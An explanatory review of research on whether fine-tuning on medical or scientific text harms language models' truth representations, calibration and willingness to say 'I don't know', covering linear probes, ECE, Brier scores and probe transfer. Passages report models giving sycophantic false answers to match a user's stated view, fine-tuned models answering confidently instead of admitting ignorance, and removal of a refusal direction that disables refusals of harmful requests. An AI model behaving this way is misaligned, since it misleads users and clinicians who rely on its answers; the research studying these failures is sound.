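# Does Fine-Tuning on Medical or Scientific Text Damage a Language Model's Sense of What Is True?

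## What fine-tuning changes and what could be lost

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a general language model, which produces text by predicting one word after another, into a specialist in a field such as medicine. Domain adaptation is the broader term for making a model better in one field, whether by training it on example answers or on more raw text. A recent example is MedGemma 2, an open model launched in December 2026 that Google trained to parse electronic health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*).

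Developers of specialist models typically point to exam results. One common test, MedQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions in the format of the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the company OpenEvidence, scored 100% on it, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. An exam score counts right answers but doesn't measure how confident the model was in its wrong ones, and the test format often rules out declining to answer. In *BioMistral*, for example, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) restricted the models they tested to the letters of the answer options, so the models could not answer "I don't know". In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) object that studies of adaptation usually track only training loss or multiple-choice accuracy.

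A specialist model can therefore score higher on a medical exam yet become less safe to rely on. Whether training on medical or scientific text has that effect depends on what the training changes in the model.

### Training stages

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, over a vast quantity of text. For a text of T tokens, it lowers the loss

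L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The outcome is a base model, which holds broad information but only continues text. Developers then refine it in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on a specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For a chat model, SFT usually means imitating example answers to example questions.

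*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, illustrates the scale of training. The largest of its six models was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more in "mid-training", which keeps the next-token objective but uses more carefully curated text. The developers then applied reinforcement learning in five domains, merged the results into one model and finished with a round of SFT.

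One of those five domains was following instructions with abstention, which means declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. The developers generated factual questions from public passages and had a language model review each one. They kept the target answer for questions about general or clearly dated facts, and replaced it with a label meaning "I don't know" when the answer depended on a particular product, record, version or moment. They then sampled four attempts at each question and kept only the attempts that were fully correct or abstained.

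A general model may already have been trained to decline to answer some questions before it is fine-tuned for a specific domain. If every question in a medical dataset has an answer, fine-tuning on it adds thousands of examples of answering and none of declining.

### Routes to a specialist model

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes two usual ways to build a medical model: continued pretraining followed by SFT, or SFT directly on labelled medical data.

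Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on raw text from the field. To make BioMistral, a well-known example, Labrak and colleagues started with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a general model with about seven billion weights that already followed instructions. They trained it on three billion tokens from roughly 1.47 million documents in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical papers. Raw papers contain no examples of helpful exchanges with users, so this training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. One remedy is to blend the adapted weights with the original ones. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues did this for DeFineMed, a family of models adapted to German medical text.

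SFT lowers the same kind of loss, normally counted only over the tokens of the example answer. Med42 is a medical model made this way. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists medical exam questions, flashcards and general question-and-answer material among the training data for Med42's second version. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) classifies the eight-billion-weight version as clinical instruction-tuning that updates every weight.

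Updating every weight is expensive, and many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

y = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

Here x is the input to the matrix and y is its output. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, and the constant α scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while training a rank-16 correction adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many.

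Clinical Camel is a medical model of this type. According to *Augmented Risk Prediction for the Onset of Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), its developers adapted the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at reduced precision. The training data included 100,000 synthetic dialogues. In *DocTalk*, Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (2026) built only 500 question-and-answer pairs from hospital discharge summaries and used LoRA to tune six models in ten passes over them, changing about 0.36% of each model's weights.

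LoRA determines which weights change, and a developer can use it with either kind of training data. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA for the Clinical Domain* (2023) used it for next-token training on clinical notes. Training a small percentage of the weights does not guarantee a small effect. Gohar and colleagues added corrections to both the attention and the feed-forward parts of the network, so the 0.36% of weights they trained can alter nearly every computation that leads to an answer.

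### Three possible losses

The phrase "a sense of what is true" covers three properties of a model that need not rise and fall together.

One possible loss is in the model's internal representations. As the model processes text, each layer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. In many models, the hidden states of true and false statements differ systematically. "Insulin lowers blood sugar" is true and "Insulin raises blood sugar" is false. "Quorvaxin lowers blood sugar" is a "neither" statement because quorvaxin is an invented drug, so the sentence has no real-world truth value for the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its hidden states, which could blur the distinctions among these kinds of statements.

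Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) gives the usual standard, which is that predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Fine-tuning could plausibly disturb calibration. If a phrase continues one way in 70% of the pretraining text, the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 70%. But an SFT dataset often has a single answer per question, and repeated passes over a small set push the probability of that answer towards 100%.

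Abstention, the remaining property, depends on more than internal knowledge. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, divide honesty into recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing that recognition faithfully. The readout links the two. It is the process by which information in hidden states reaches, or fails to reach, the answer. This distinction matters in practice because they found the internal signal largely intact in a model that general question-answering fine-tuning had made less honest.

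Each property can fail while the other two hold, as these invented cases show.

| What fails | What still holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal encoding | Calibration and abstention | Hidden states no longer separate true from false statements about drug interactions. On two-option questions the model gives each option about 50% and is right half the time. When it may decline, it does. |
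| Calibration | Internal encoding and abstention | Hidden states still separate true from false, and the model declines questions about invented drugs. The answers it does give carry 95% confidence, and 70% of them are right. |
| Abstention | Internal encoding and calibration | Hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On hard questions the model gives its best answer a 30% probability and is right 30% of the time, but it prints that answer anyway with no warning. |

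A rule that withholds low-probability answers may be enough to fix a model in the bottom row, but it cannot restore the information that a model in the top row has lost.

### Measures of each loss

To examine the internal encoding, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. They collect labelled statements, record the hidden state h that each one produces at a chosen layer, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

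s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector w marks a truth direction, along which the two kinds separate. Researchers then score the probe on statements it was not fitted to. In probe transfer they fit it on one model and apply it unchanged to another, which tests whether the direction itself has stayed in place. A successful probe demonstrates that the information is present in the hidden states. It does not demonstrate that the model uses the information when it answers.

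The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ P(s_true = s_false)

Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The same measure works for confidence, with right and wrong answers in place of true and false statements. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence value leaves it unchanged but may ruin calibration.

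For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

ECE has a blind spot. A model that attached 65% confidence to every answer and got 65% right would have an ECE of zero, yet its confidence would be useless for picking out the errors. The Brier score works answer by answer instead. With pᵢ the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

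Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score penalises poor calibration and also a failure to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

A hypothetical example shows how a model's calibration can worsen while its accuracy improves. Before medical training, the model answers 200 questions, 100 at 90% confidence and 100 at 60% confidence. It gets 70 of the first group and 60 of the second right, so its accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. After training, the model gives all 200 answers at 95% confidence and gets 140 right. Its accuracy has risen to 70%, but its ECE has also risen, to 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

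| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.273 |
| Wrong answers given at 80% confidence or more | 30 | 60 |

The last row matters most to a hospital. Suppose the hospital sends every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor for review. Before training, the doctor sees 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, and another 30 wrong answers are used without review. After training, no answers fall below 80%, so all 60 wrong answers are used without review. Training cuts the total number of wrong answers from 70 to 60 but doubles the number that go unreviewed.

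### The matched pair

These numbers measure the effect of fine-tuning only if we compare the specialist model with its own starting model or with a sibling made from the same base. If we had compared the trained model above with an unrelated general model whose ECE was 0.30, the specialist would have looked better calibrated, even though its training had made its calibration worse.

Jeong and colleagues compared each medical model with the general model it came from, after finding that developers often compared medical models with systems of a different design and size, such as Clinical Camel with GPT-4. They chose the prompt format and worked examples separately for each model, because a prompt tuned for one can handicap the other, and they used a statistical resampling test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. They left Med42 out of their discussion of several exams because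 its training data included those question sets.

A medical model is not always compared with the general model it was built from. Doshi compared BioMistral with version 0.3 of Mistral 7B Instruct, but BioMistral was built from version 0.1. Doshi also compared OpenBioLLM, an eight-billion-weight medical model built on Llama 3, with Phi-3.5-mini, a general model with 3.8 billion weights and a different architecture. Doshi acknowledges this second mismatch. Differences in results within such a pair reflect both medical training and every other difference between the two models.

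Even when a fine-tuned model is compared with its actual starting model, the results can be hard to interpret if the starting model is a raw base model. The eight-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM began as plain Llama 3, before any training to follow instructions, and its adaptation included both medical text and medical SFT. If it declined fewer questions than its base, the cause could be the medical content or just the practice in answering. Comparing it with a model that had the same base and a similar amount of SFT on general questions would help separate the two. Testing intermediate versions also helps. Doll and colleagues evaluated DeFineMed's starting model, the model after continued pretraining and the final blend, so a change can be traced to the step that produced it.

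## How language models encode true, false and fictional statements

Fine-tuning can damage a model's internal sense of truth only if the model had one beforehand. Researchers have looked for one mainly in general models, and most of this work does not compare a model before and after further training. There is strong evidence that hidden states carry information about truth. It is less clear how far that information extends across subjects, and whether it reflects truth itself or something that usually accompanies truth, such as familiarity.

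### Finding a truth direction

A truth direction can come from simple averages as well as from a fitted classifier. It is the difference between the average hidden state of the true statements (μ⁺) and that of the false ones (μ⁻):

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new statement with hidden state h is the dot product θ·h. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ = (2, 0). A statement at (2.5, 4) scores 5, while the midpoint between the averages scores 4, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

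In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied this method to three sizes of Llama 2. They wrote short statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", so that the true and false versions differed in little except their truth. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The two sets of statements differed in both subject and sentence structure, so the probes had detected something more abstract than either.

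They also tested whether the direction affects how the model labels statements. They added θ to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting false statements toward TRUE and 0.97 for shifting true statements toward FALSE. A direction found by logistic regression, the more common way to fit a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified statements with similar accuracy.

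The truth probes must have used something beyond the probability of the text, although true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Among plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it. Among negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". They then fitted a probe to text with no factual content that ended in either a very likely or a less likely token. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge.

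Truth probes can fail on negated statements in a model's early layers. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to plain statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true-false pair backwards. A probe that had learned how closely "Paris" and "France" go together would behave this way. The problem disappears in the middle layers, but a researcher who probed only an early layer could mistake word association for truth.

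### Truth inside fiction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond cities and vocabulary to cover five kinds of truth: true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, true within a work of fiction, and ethically right. The fictional set includes the true statement "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and the false statement "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark". In Llama 3.3 70B, a general chat model, a probe fitted to any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and also worked well on the other four.

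A probe fitted to real-world facts also ranks a correct statement about Frodo, a fictional character, above an incorrect one. The probe seems to track agreement with the model's training text more closely than accuracy about the real world. Separating true from false is therefore a different task from separating fact from fiction, and a model could in principle keep a near-perfect score on the first while losing the ability to do the second.

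The transfer result does not show whether models also encode that a statement is fictional. AUROC measures how well the probe separates fictional truths from fictional falsehoods, not where either group scores relative to real facts. Two invented sets of average probe scores illustrate this limitation, assuming that individual scores stay close to each average.

| Statements | Model A | Model B |
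|---|---|---|
| Real and true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Real and false | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True in the story | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| False in the story | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both models, the AUROC is 1 for real statements and for fictional ones. But a cut-off of 0.7 picks out the real facts in Model A, while no cut-off on this probe does in Model B. To tell such models apart, researchers have to test real and fictional statements together.

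Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted to the five kinds of truth transferred poorly to sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and technology questions, then asked again with a biography presenting the user as an expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, as it did in 8.5% of cases, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. The probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies, barely better than chance. A probe fitted to all the datasets together, however, did well on all of them.

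They conclude that models have many truth directions, some specific to one kind of statement and others shared by several or all. A failed transfer between two datasets does not rule out a shared direction, because a probe fitted to one dataset may miss it. They also found that post-training changes this arrangement by moving sycophantic lying further from the other kinds.

The most general direction was only weakly related to correct answers. Ying and colleagues separated it from the specific ones and added each in turn to the computations of a Llama model with eight billion parameters while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question they measured log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07.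 Both effects are small and changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer.

One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, a general probe might help monitor a model but not show how it arrives at its answers. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but on an easier task in which the model only had to label a statement it was given.

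### Invented drugs and a third category

Both of these studies sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model needs a third option for claims it has no basis to judge. If K is the knowledge a model has absorbed in training, φ is a statement and ¬φ is its negation, they define the options as follows:

- true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
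- false: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither: both probabilities fall below their thresholds, ζ and ξ

One of the three datasets contains statements about what drugs treat, with the real ones drawn from the DrugBank database. "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is true. "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" is false. "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" is neither, because a program made up both names. The dataset has about 2,960 true statements, 2,940 false ones and 1,000 that are neither, in plain and negated forms. The other two datasets cover the locations of cities and the meanings of words.

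One of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three criticisms of earlier probes is that most place truth and falsehood at opposite ends of a single line, which in effect assumes that P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K). For a statement about Alostat, both probabilities may be low, but a two-way probe must still classify it as true or false.

They also object that earlier work treats human labels as a record of what the model has learned. A small model may never have seen PR-104 in training, in which case the label "true" reflects what is in DrugBank, not what the model has learned. Researchers also can't read a raw probe score as a degree of belief, because a score of 0.5 could result from either uncertainty in the model or an inaccurate probe.

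The remaining criticism is that most probes read only the hidden state at the last token, on the assumption that the model carries the relevant signal to the end of the sentence. In the zolpidem example, nothing is false until the word "angina" appears, and the signal may be strongest there.

Their own probe, sAwMIL, examines every token. It first looks for the few tokens in each statement that best indicate the statement's category. It then keeps only the high-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "angina", and fits a linear classifier to them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat the procedure for each category (true, false and neither) against the other two, then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They also use conformal prediction, a method that checks scores against held-out labelled examples and returns a set of possible labels. The set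 contains the right label at least as often as the researcher specifies, say 90% of the time. More than one label in the set means the prediction is uncertain.

The study tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, including two medical ones. Two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. The new probe made fewer such errors and transferred best from one dataset to another. Its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent, scoring 1.93 on a measure that would be close to 1 if both lay on one line and 2 if they were fully independent.

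The comparison somewhat favors the three-way probe, because the researchers fitted the two-way probes without any "neither" statements and used "neither" as the label for cases those probes could not resolve. An ordinary three-way classifier that read only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on new statements from its own dataset. Much of the improvement therefore came from adding the third category.

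Every "neither" statement contains a made-up name, such as Alostat, so a probe could pick out these statements because the names are unfamiliar, without detecting anything about truth. Good transfer from drugs to cities does not rule this out, since the invented city names are unfamiliar too. Testing for this requires fiction that the model has probably read, so that the names are familiar.

### Treating fiction as true

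*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added fictional statements to the same three datasets, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "The Trump Virus is indicated for the treatment of Xenovirus Takis-B." The expanded version of the study covers 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion weights, including two medical models.

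They fit a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. The true statements that the probe classifies correctly form the baseline set of "beliefs", B₀. Next they relabel one group of neither statements as true and refit the probe, which gives a new set B₁. The retraction rate is the share of baseline beliefs that the new probe no longer classes as true:

ρ = |B₀ \ B₁| / |B₀|

Only the labels change, while the model and its hidden states stay the same. If true statements are well separated from false ones, with room for the relabelled statements on the true side, the boundary can move to include the relabelled statements without excluding any true ones. If the relabelled statements are mixed in with the false ones, the boundary has to move further and may exclude some true statements.

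For medical statements, the 21 models' baseline sets contain 12,679 beliefs in total. The rates below are calculated from the counts that Dies and colleagues report.

| Statements relabelled as true | Beliefs withdrawn | Retraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names patterned on real ones | 384 | 3.0% |
| Invented, with names patterned on fictional ones | 396 | 3.1% |
| Fictional, all | 237 | 1.9% |
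| Fictional, only those true in their story | 252 | 2.0% |
| Random noise | 389 | 3.1% |

Dies and colleagues conclude from their study as a whole that unfamiliar statements disturb truth judgments more than familiar fiction does. The medical probe results support this only weakly, because meaningless noise displaced as many beliefs as the invented drugs did. That noise, shown in the last row, consists of random numbers with the same average and spread as real hidden states. The finding that about 97% or more of medical beliefs survived every relabelling is more secure.

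Fictional medical statements may also be a poor example of familiar fiction. Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity roughly, from the probability that a model gives to the key words in each statement. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average for cities was 0.236 in true statements, 0.167 in fictional ones and about 0.02 in invented ones. For medicine, the averages were 0.378, 0.057 and 0.031. By this measure, fictional drugs and diseases are much closer to invented ones than to real ones, which may be one reason the contrast is less clear in medicine.

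Dies and colleagues found much larger effects when they used prompts. They gave each model a list of statements that counted as true under the new definition, then asked it to classify others. When the list included invented statements, the median model withdrew about half of its beliefs about cities (0.51 or 0.53, depending on how the names were made). When it included fictional statements, the model withdrew about a quarter (0.27). The pattern was the same for word definitions and weaker for medicine. These results don't show that the models kept the truth internally and failed to express it, because changing the prompt also changes the hidden states, which the probe experiment left untouched.

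The medical statements that the probes stopped classifying as true were often borderline. In 12 of the 21 models, they included treatments that are nearly right, such as morphine for colic. In nine, they included broad claims where a narrower one would be safer, such as doxycycline for bacterial infections. In four, they included statements that confused a treatment with a side effect, as with the cancer drug ponatinib and coronary artery disease. This part of the study is exploratory, and a language model drafted the categories before the researchers reviewed them. Still, the examples suggest that a test of only clear-cut facts would miss the claims whose classification is most likely to change.

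The number of withdrawn beliefs depends heavily on the probe. When Dies and colleagues repeated the noise test with a probe based on the difference between averages, 6,990 of 13,062 medical beliefs (54%) were withdrawn, compared with 3% for sAwMIL. The hidden states of the real statements were the same in both tests. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler probe's sensitivity to anything that shifts the averages, rather than to instability in the models.

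### What a probe score can show

A probe can also succeed by exploiting wording. If the false statements in a dataset tend to contain certain words, a classifier that sees only the text will do well, and so will a probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe against a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input:

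share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.63 covers 10% of the available range if the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, but 88% if the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.70. Garg rechecked four influential probing claims against a floor computed from the text alone and found that the text largely explained some of them.

Researchers who study truth in language models have partial defences against this problem. Marks and Tegmark used a fixed template within each dataset, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included negated statements, in which the word "not" reverses the truth value. Testing whether results transfer to another subject also helps, because quirks of wording in one dataset seldom carry over to the next.

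Garg's method also helps avoid mistaking a change in the data for a damaged representation. In one experiment, small models learned to combine the results of several studies, as a medical meta-analysis does. A probe for one of the quantities needed in that calculation explained 64% of its variation on familiar data but only 40% after the data changed. The new data contained less information for any probe to find, so the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%. The share recovered was 78% before the change and 82% after.

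The same question applies to the most direct test of truth directions in medicine. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted probes to four general models using MedQA questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer. They then varied one feature of the input at a time.

| Change in the input | Average fall in AUROC |
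|---|---|
| Textbook prose to patient language, clinical notes or slang | about 0.10 |
| Medical specialties absent from the probe's training data | about 0.03 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, based on Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

Changing the medical specialty made little difference to the probe's performance, which is encouraging for probing medical models. Performance fell more when the questions came from a different exam, even though they were still medical. The format of the questions did not explain the fall, and Mishra and colleagues suspect that the signal is partly tied to the structure of each dataset. Harder questions could also lower performance, since a probe cannot recover knowledge that the model lacks.

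Their probes scored 6 to 11 AUROC points higher than two measures of uncertainty taken from the model's output, but only matched the simpler method of asking the model whether an answer is correct and reading the probability it gives to "Yes". The raw probe scores were also badly miscalibrated.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the model's internal activations and seeing whether the output changes, as Marks and Tegmark did. But an effect on the output doesn't prove that the direction they changed represents truth. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction taken from their likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with facts, scored 0.70 for switching the output from false to true and 0.54 for the reverse. They could not explain why it worked so well.

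Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say a direction should classify new statements correctly, transfer to other subjects, and change the probability of the correct word more than that of a random one. On the last test, sAwMIL's direction for "true" had a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the difference between averages. Another earlier probe reached 0.411 but did not transfer well, and only sAwMIL passed all three tests.

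None of these tests separates truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to do so, as are most facts about cities and many about drugs. A probe that detects widely repeated claims would pass all of these tests. It would fail on claims about a treatment recommended in older papers but discredited by later trials, so a probe meant for medical models needs such claims in its test set.

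## Probing the same model before and after fine-tuning

Probing the same model before and after fine-tuning is the most direct way to find out whether the training damages its internal encoding of truth. Most researchers who have done this studied general models, looking either at the post-training that turns a base model into a chat assistant or at fine-tuning on general questions and answers. They found that simple true and false statements usually remain separable, but that training can greatly change how well the model's answers reflect the difference. There is much less evidence about medical models.

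### Truth directions after general post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, with the general chat models built from them. It also tests a version of each base model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

They first tested where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state with the matching one from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". If the swap pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that layer and token position carried some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating the swap at every layer and token position produces a map of where that knowledge is stored. In the Llama family, the maps of the base and tuned models had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher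 on all seven sets of statements. One of those sets came from the SFT data, so the stability extends to facts the model saw during fine-tuning.

The maps are fairly coarse, though, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. On some sets, the largest difference between two maps was still 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also moved hidden states between the base and tuned models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the old representations of facts and has developed new ones that the base model can't use.

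They fitted difference-of-averages probes for truth itself on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy of two such probes on the Llama chat model's hidden states.

| Test statements | Probe fitted to the chat model | Probe fitted to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
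| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the chat model, the base model's probe was about as accurate as the chat model's own, and on three sets it was more accurate. Accuracy is a demanding measure of transfer because it can fall if fine-tuning shifts all the scores past the probe's cut-off, even when their order stays the same. Du and colleagues also added the base model's direction to the chat model's hidden states. This switched TRUE and FALSE answers about as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch.

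Post-training changed the direction linked to refusing harmful requests much more than it changed the truth direction. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. The change was less complete in the SFT version, where adding the base model's direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. These results show that post-training can preserve one direction and largely replace another. A model with an intact truth direction may therefore still have lost its habit of declining to answer, although refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from admitting ignorance about a drug.

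Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons" could explain why chat models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain the difference.

A probe can keep working after fine-tuning even if the direction that separates true statements from false ones has moved. Suppose the average representations of true and false statements in the starting model differ by 2 units along one axis, and the probe measures only that axis. If fine-tuning rotates this difference by 30 degrees without changing its length, the probe still measures a gap of 2 × cos 30° ≈ 1.73 units, or 87% of the original. The AUROC hardly changes if individual statements lie close to the average for their group.

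Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this effect with probes for harmful requests in four model families. Some of the tuned models had heavy supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. Training rotated the direction between safe and unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the unchanged probe's AUROC moved by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. In the heavily tuned models, rotation alone would have left the probe with 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes, but the probe kept 88% to 98%. Because these probes detect harmful requests, the results are only indirect evidence about truth. They do show that the angle between two directions is a poor measure of damage unless someone also tests the old probe on the new model.

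Du and colleagues used short, uncontroversial statements. The stability they found may not extend to subtler failures, since Ying and colleagues saw post-training move sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance, same internal signal

If a model becomes less honest after fine-tuning but its internal signal survives, the problem may be in how it uses that signal when it answers. Shi and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, once with LoRA and once by updating every weight. They then tested it on FalseQA, a set of questions built on false premises. A medical example would be "Why does insulin raise blood sugar?" The model's honesty on FalseQA fell substantially during fine-tuning.

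Next they trained the less honest model on examples that teach it to answer "I don't know" when a question is beyond its knowledge. Its honesty rebounded sharply after only 60 training steps. They took this as a first sign that the model could still recognise such questions and had only stopped answering them with "I don't know".

In their last step, Shi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the fine-tuned model's hidden states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The AUROC was high in every layer they examined. It stayed high when they fitted probes to the starting model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned one. The result was similar when fine-tuning had updated every weight. They conclude that fine-tuning left the model's awareness of its knowledge limits intact but damaged its ability to express that awareness.

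The transferred probes are the better evidence. They show that the hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions remained separable after fine-tuning, with the boundary in roughly the same place. They don't show that the model can recognize the limits of its own knowledge, because a question with a false premise is unanswerable for any model. Probing for those limits, which differ between models, would require questions sorted by whether this particular model can answer them.

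The wording of the questions may also help the probes. A difference in vocabulary between the two kinds of question could explain high scores in every layer, including early ones where the model has done little processing. Tsatsos tested for this by comparing the probes for harmful requests with classifiers that saw only the text. The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on questions designed to defeat keyword matching, but by as little as 0.03 on another set.

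Most importantly for medicine, a probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions has not been tested on separating true from false claims. A model could identify a question about an invented drug as unanswerable and still fail to distinguish a correct dose from a dangerous one.

Quick recovery is weaker evidence than the probes. The model may recover quickly because the knowledge survived, or because "say 'I don't know' more often" is an easy rule to learn. The two measures of honesty that Shi and colleagues report help tell these apart. One is the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. The other is the refusal gap. If r is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions and f is the rate on answerable ones, and half the questions are unanswerable, then

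F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

refusal gap = r − f

A model that declines every question has r = f = 1. Its F1 is 67%, which looks respectable, but its refusal gap is zero.

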